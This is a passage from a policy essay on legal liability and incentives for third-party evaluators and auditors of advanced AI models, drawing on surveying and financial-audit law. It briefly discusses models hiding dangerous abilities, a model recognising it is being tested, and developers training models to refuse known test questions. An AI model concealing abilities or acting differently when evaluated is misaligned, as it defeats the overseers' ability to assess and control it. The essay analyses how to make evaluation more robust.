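#### Financial losses and injuries

Investors who lost money after relying on an evaluator's public report would probably struggle to sue it, because American courts, like English ones, often restrict such claims. But the American *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, says that someone who carelessly performs a service needed to protect other people can be liable for their physical injuries. One ground for liability is that somebody relied on the service.

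Suppose an evaluator carelessly reports that a model can't help with a biological attack. The developer relies on the report and releases the model, which an attacker then uses to injure people. The victims could argue that the evaluator's service was supposed to protect them. A disclaimer would be a weaker defence against them than it was against Barclays.

They would still have a hard case, because they would have to prove that careful testing would have revealed the ability, that the developer would then have held the model back or fixed it, and that this would have stopped the attack. The evaluator could also blame the attacker. An Illinois auditor would have a further defence, because it had agreed to check compliance with the law rather than search for every dangerous ability.

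Evaluators therefore probably face less legal risk from the new laws than from ordinary negligence law, and even the risk from negligence law is uncertain. They may hedge anyway. American radiologists greatly overestimated how likely they were to be sued, and evaluators could make the same mistake because they have no past cases to judge by.

### Auditing without settled standards

The Illinois Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" before anyone has agreed on them for advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are only beginning to develop. An auditor may protect itself from this uncertainty by narrowing the audit's scope or avoiding firm conclusions.

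Auditors can check many of the Act's duties without a standard for a safe model. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and an auditor can compare when staff had good reason to believe an incident had occurred with when it was reported. General assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 already explain how to gather evidence and report a conclusion on almost any subject. The developer's framework supplies more of the criteria, and auditors have until 2028 to develop better methods.

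This is convincing for dates, documents and promised tests, but less so for judgments about whether those tests were good enough. Like the auditors of European platforms, Illinois auditors may answer the easy questions firmly and be cautious about the questions that matter most to catastrophic risk.

California's criteria could help, although the agency's deadline is the first day Illinois's audit requirement can apply. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If these groups agree on how hard an evaluator should try to draw out a hidden ability, an auditor in another state could follow the same practice and cite it in court. New York's question about vague frameworks would also help, because the auditor could report that a promise was too unclear to check without deciding whether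 the developer had broken it.

### Refusing the riskiest systems

Even with clear standards, auditors who face liability might decline the riskiest systems, as Brundage and colleagues warn. In the threshold model, this concern depends on an extra assumption. If issuing a warning fully protects an evaluator from liability, the evaluator has little to fear from an obviously dangerous system, since it can examine the system and warn about it. Refusal is more attractive if victims might sue whatever the evaluator reported, perhaps because they thought the warning was too weak.

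Defeating a weak claim against an auditor cost about $3.7 million by the American defence lawyers' rule of thumb. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that leads to such a claim, the expected legal cost is $3,700. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected cost is $185,000. An evaluator may not be able to reduce this cost much by testing better, but can avoid it by refusing the job. Evaluators would therefore be most likely to refuse the riskiest systems.

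A commercial evaluator could charge a higher fee to cover the expected cost of liability. METR charges nothing, so it could not recover even a modest cost that way, though it might accept the loss because it wants to reduce AI risks. Evaluators might also struggle to buy enough insurance. Illinois's threshold for a catastrophe includes damage of more than $1 billion, and an evaluator with $20 million could pay less than 2% of that. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow best practices.

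Illinois also complicates refusal, because every large developer must hire an auditor. If the best evaluators turned down a risky developer, it could offer them more money, which might change their minds. It could instead hire a firm with few assets and little reputation to lose. The Act requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, which should exclude the least competent firms. But a small company with a few experts could meet that requirement and still have almost no assets for victims to claim.

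## Rules meant to stop certifiers from hedging

Hedging is much cheaper than testing, so courts and regulators have tried to change certifiers' incentives. Some have made hedges less useful, while others have checked or rewarded the certifiers' work.

The first invented report can show what each rule would mean for an AI evaluator. In its biological test, a model gave useful help on 7 of 180 questions with its safety filters on, and the developer refused to allow a test with the filters off.

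### Voiding disclaimers

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a disclaimer defeated the claim. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 later required such disclaimers to be reasonable, and the House of Lords applied this test to house valuers in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989).

Jean Smith wanted to buy a house in Norwich for £18,000 and applied to a building society for a mortgage. She paid the society £36.89 for a valuation, which it ordered from a firm of surveyors. The surveyor noticed that someone had removed the chimney breasts on the first floor, but he didn't check what was holding up the chimneys above. His firm reported that the house needed no essential repairs. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the main bedroom.

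Mrs Smith's copy of the valuation had a disclaimer in red letters. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, which reprints the judges' speeches, lists four questions that Lord Griffiths thought a court should always ask about such a clause: whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the work was, and who could bear the loss, given the insurance available. The answers all favoured Mrs Smith. She could not negotiate, many buyers of cheap houses could not afford a second survey, a careful look would have revealed the fault, and surveyors carry insurance. She kept her damages of about £4,380.

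In a second case that the Lords heard at the same time, the Court of Appeal had held that the disclaimer prevented any duty of care from arising, which left no liability for the Act to control. The Lords rejected this, holding that a court must first ask whether the duty would exist without the disclaimer. Otherwise any firm could avoid the Act by wording its disclaimer to deny the duty.

The surveyors' barrister warned that valuers who could not disclaim liability would "take more time and produce more gloomy reports", and that more expensive insurance would raise fees. He was predicting that valuers would both investigate more and issue warnings more readily.

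The building society Abbey National had begun to offer buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report with it. The surveyor did the same work for both. Liability added £100 to the fee for a £20,000 house and £200 for a £200,000 one, and few buyers chose it. If every claim cost as much as Mrs Smith's damages, £100 a house would pay for a claim on one house in 44. Legal fees would use up some of that money, but Lord Griffiths also expected insurance to cost much less than the new report's price implied.

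It is unclear whether fees rose or valuers left the market after 1989. The judgment allows a fairly good comparison between modest houses and other property, because the Lords left open whether disclaimers could still protect valuers of very expensive houses, large blocks of flats and industrial property. If fees and pessimistic valuations had increased only for modest houses, the ruling would be the likely cause. If valuers had become better at detecting serious defects, fewer buyers would have discovered them later.

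Parliament has gone further for company auditors. Section 532 of the Companies Act 2006, *Voidness of provisions protecting auditors from liability* (2021), voids any clause that exempts an auditor from liability to the company for a negligent audit, and any promise by the company to cover the auditor's losses. The Act does allow agreed caps on liability, which auditors have been able to use since 6 April 2008, according to CMS Law-Now's *Auditors' liability limitation agreements* (2008). Shareholders must approve the cap, and the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that a court can replace one that is not fair and reasonable.

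ICAEW's *Auditor liability limitation agreements* argues that liability should be capped because auditors of the largest companies can hardly buy enough insurance and a single claim could drive a firm out of the market. ICAEW represents accountants, so it has an interest in caps. British auditors could not cap their liability before 2008, and large firms still audited the largest companies. But smaller firms may have avoided big clients because their liability would be uncapped, and those firms would not appear in a count of the clients' auditors.

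The ban covers only what auditors owe the company, so it did not stop them from adding the paragraph that disclaims responsibility to banks and everyone else.

If a British evaluator carelessly cleared the model in the biological test, a disclaimer would not protect it from claims by people who were injured. It is less certain whether the disclaimer would defeat claims by businesses that only lost money. Members of the public cannot bargain with the evaluator or order their own test, which counts against the disclaimer. But finding a hidden ability is hard, and the losses could be far too large to insure. Lord Griffiths said that in such cases it might be reasonable to exclude liability or limit it to the adviser's insurance. *Smith v Eric S Bush* might help claimants least where a certifier's mistake would do the most damage, and a legislature that wanted to void these disclaimers would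 probably need to say so and allow a cap on liability.

Even if a rule voids the disclaimer, the evaluator could still write that every model "may provide help with biological attacks". In the threshold model, a caveat with little downside for the evaluator weakened its incentive to improve its testing about as much as an effective disclaimer did, so voiding the disclaimer doesn't help much if the caveat still protects the evaluator from liability.

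### Refusing empty reports

A regulator can instead refuse to accept a report that reaches no conclusion. Companies with publicly traded securities in the United States must file audited accounts with the SEC. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer of opinion "for any reason", meaning that the auditor reaches no conclusion, does not satisfy the filing rules. If the auditor reaches a conclusion but makes an exception for something it could not examine, SEC staff treat the required audit as not done. The filing then counts as late, which can stop the company from using some of the simpler ways to sell securities. Waivers are rare, and the company must get one before filing.

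This rule makes the client, who usually controls the auditor's access, bear the consequences of an empty report. A company that withholds its records gets a report it can't use. The auditor also has to look for other evidence. For example, an auditor who was absent when the company counted its stock must check the stock another way and cannot just mention the absence as a limitation.

The SEC also restricts hedging in going-concern opinions. The auditor has to use the words "substantial doubt" and cannot make the conclusion conditional, as in "If the bank does not renew the loan, there may be substantial doubt."

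Stock exchanges can add to the pressure. Compliance Week reprints an auditor's disclaimer from a 2004 audit of internal controls. The auditor said it could not finish because the company had not completed its own assessment. The same page links to a May 2005 story about Nasdaq threatening to delist a company over a disclaimed opinion.

The SEC can easily keep disclaimers out of filings, but this doesn't prove that auditors collect the missing evidence. An auditor under pressure from a desperate client might give a clean opinion on thin evidence, or resign. The SEC also rejects adverse opinions, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are wrong. That makes sense for accounts because the company can correct them and file again. An AI regulator that copied this part of the rule would refuse the reports it most needs to see, so it should accept adverse reports and reject only those that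 reach no conclusion.

Suppose a regulator did this for biological tests and required a conclusion about the model with its filters off. The developer in the example could no longer refuse that test and still get a valid report, so it would probably allow it. The European rules for platform audits are weaker because they accept an explanation in place of a conclusion.

Some gaps are not the developer's fault, however. Apollo Research could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. If a regulator rejected that report, the evaluator would be tempted to invent a conclusion. A regulator could instead reject reports whose gaps come from limited access, accept those whose gaps come from limited testing methods, and then decide for itself whether the developer may release a model that evaluators don't know how to test. Developers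 and evaluators would then have a reason to describe access problems as method problems, so someone would have to check the cause of each gap.

### Fixing the minimum work

Certifiers who work for a fixed fee have a reason to stop early. An English judge addressed this in *Roberts v J Hampson & Co*, a valuation case that Lord Templeman later quoted with approval in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. Surveyors normally allowed about half an hour for a small house. The judge held that if a £19,000 house needed two hours, the surveyor had to spend them, whatever the fee. Surveyors did not routinely have to move furniture or lift carpets, but if they saw something suspicious and the trail led under a carpet, they had to take reasonable steps to follow it.

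This rule requires a modest minimum inspection and adds a duty to follow up warning signs. Mrs Smith's surveyor had done the routine inspection and had seen that the chimney breasts were missing, so his failure was in not checking the structure above them.

For the biological test, the minimum could include questions with the filters off and further training, and the developer and evaluator would not be allowed to drop either, even by agreement. A duty to investigate warning signs would apply if, for example, the model answered hard questions well but failed easy ones, which might mean it was hiding an ability. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to choose their own measures.

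A developer that knew the 180 questions in a fixed test could train the model to refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact. It is therefore safer to specify the kinds of test and the amount of work, and to keep the questions secret.

### Inspecting the certifier's files

A minimum does little unless someone checks that the certifier did the work. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the files of firms that audit public companies, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. The PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets* reports that in 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits. It chooses most audits because they seem risky and some at random. The most serious findings are that an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, whether or not the opinion was right.

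The PCAOB can act on careless work before any harm occurs, as the California agency that will oversee AI auditors will be able to do. In the speech *Looking to the Future*, PCAOB board member Botic argued that much of the benefit of inspections comes from auditors knowing that an inspector might review their files. Many firms cut partners' pay after a bad finding.

#### Whether audits improved

Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looks at foreign companies that report to the SEC and compares the auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often gave going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls, and they allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had shown no observable difference before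 inspections began.

Auditors may have issued more going-concern opinions only because they lowered their threshold for issuing one, which could also explain the increase when liability rose. The fall in manipulation is better evidence that auditors did better work, though some of it might also come from auditors being more conservative in general.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors identified more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. The clients that received these opinions deserved them, so the auditors had not simply become more conservative. Fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

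The improvement seems to extend beyond the files inspectors might read. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* that a foreign auditor's first inspection improved its audits of clients not listed in the United States. Together, these studies are probably better evidence of improved detection than most of the research on liability. But they are about accounting, where inspectors can check the work against agreed standards.

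#### Ways round inspection

Auditors can put their effort where they expect an inspector to look. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined audit firms' inspections of their own work, which are often predictable. Teams worked harder on the audits that the firm later chose to inspect. They returned to their previous effort after a good rating, but kept working harder for that client after a bad one. An outside inspector can reduce this problem by choosing files at random after the reports are finished.

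Inspection can also lead to defensive work. Botic mentions complaints that partners are so anxious about findings that they "over-audit", though he takes this partly as a sign that inspections affect behaviour. An industry analysis cited by NACD, an association of company directors, found that inspectors had judged 31% of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022. Only 37 of the 4,668, less than 1%, led to a major correction of the accounts. NACD rightly concludes that a deficiency is not the same as an audit failure, but the low figure doesn't show that the checks were unnecessary. Most companies' accounts are roughly right, so an auditor who skips a check will usually miss nothing serious.

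The inspector may also become lax. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the Big Four's combined rate of serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% over the same period. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a fall in the combined rate as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and argues that the improvement is too large to be entirely real. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and the PCAOB's budget had fallen by 9%, according to Canadian Accountant.

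The post describes this as speculation. Inspectors were still finding faults at two smaller firms, where deficiency rates were about a third, but the suspicion is mainly that they went easy on the largest firms. Outsiders can't check because draft findings are confidential. The post suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report. It seems sensible for an inspector of AI evaluators to publish such changes routinely.

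An inspector of the biological test could read the model's answers and check who decided that the 7 useful ones contained only textbook material. The inspector could also ask the same model some of the questions again. Inspection could be more informative for AI than for accounts, because a developer can keep a copy of a model, while an accountant can't rerun a company's year.

It matters that the inspector opens individual files, because an evaluator could have an excellent procedures manual and still ask the model weak questions. Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, wants inspections to focus more on firms' systems of quality control (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), while Botic is reluctant to give up checks of individual audits.

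### Protecting diligent work

Another approach is to exempt evaluators from liability if they meet a stated standard. A clear standard of care works well in economic models of auditing.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing of AI companies if the auditor follows established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", where victims could not claim from the auditor and the developer could avoid liability by pointing to the audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of this body's standards.

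The threshold model suggests that this protection could be a strong incentive to test properly. An evaluator with an L of 10 expects to lose 0.430 per model with ordinary tests. Suppose better tests raise d from 1.5 to 2 and also earn it legal protection, which lowers L to 1. Its expected loss then falls by 0.360 to 0.070. This reduction is nearly three times the 0.129 it would get from better tests without protection.

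But a protected evaluator has little reason to warn. With L at 1, it raises its threshold and catches only 46% of dangerous models, compared with 79% when it had worse tests and full liability. The protection should therefore depend on what the evaluator reports as well as which tests it runs. For the biological test, the standard could require the evaluator to publish the number of useful answers and to warn if that number passes a set limit.

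The usual objection to such rules is that certifiers will follow them without thinking. Comfort letters, which apply the same 135-day limit to every company, are a mild example. TÜV SÜD's defence that its declarations for the Brumadinho dam met the legal requirements is a much more troubling one.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry about box-ticking and want standards to keep up with the industry. One answer is to withdraw the protection from an evaluator that ignored a specific warning sign, like the surveyor who didn't look above the missing chimney breasts. This brings back some of the uncertainty the standard was meant to remove, since a court with hindsight may treat almost anything as a warning sign. The trade-off is probably worth it for biological tests, because a fixed list of tests would go out of date within months and an evaluator that has noticed something odd is often the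 only one in a position to investigate it.

### Asking for probabilities

An evaluator who makes many estimates such as "there is a 20% chance that the model will help with an attack" can be scored on them, whereas the statement that the model "may help with an attack" can never turn out to be wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

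Suppose a second team will repeat the biological test with the filters off. The first evaluator has to estimate the chance that the model will give this team useful help on at least 20 of the 180 questions, and privately believes it is 20%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, to please the developer | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
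| 20%, the honest estimate | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40%, to be safe | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50%, to avoid committing itself | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest estimate has the best expected score. In general, if the evaluator believes the probability is q and states p, its expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term penalizes shading the estimate in either direction and is zero only when p equals q. The first term rewards investigation. Suppose another week of testing would leave the evaluator believing the probability is 5% three times out of four and 65% otherwise. Its expected score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.09.

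Small distortions barely change the expected score, however. Stating 15% instead of 20% adds only 0.0025. A client's goodwill or a slightly better position in court could easily be worth more than that to the evaluator. The score has to affect something the evaluator cares about, such as its accreditation, and even then it will discourage large distortions much more than small ones.

Scoring also requires many outcomes. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but catastrophes are far too rare. If each of 20 models has a 1% chance of causing one, there will probably be none, and a careless evaluator who stated 0.1% will then score better than a careful one who stated 1%. It would take 69 models to make a catastrophe more likely than not, and the careful evaluator would score better only after one had happened.

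Evaluators could instead estimate results that will soon be known, such as what a second team will find when it tests the same model more thoroughly. A regulator could pay for these second tests on a random sample of models and score every evaluator's estimates against the results. The evaluator should not choose the question, since it would pick an easy one, and the second team should not see the evaluator's estimate. The scores would measure how well an evaluator predicts the second team's findings, but they would not reveal an ability that both teams missed.
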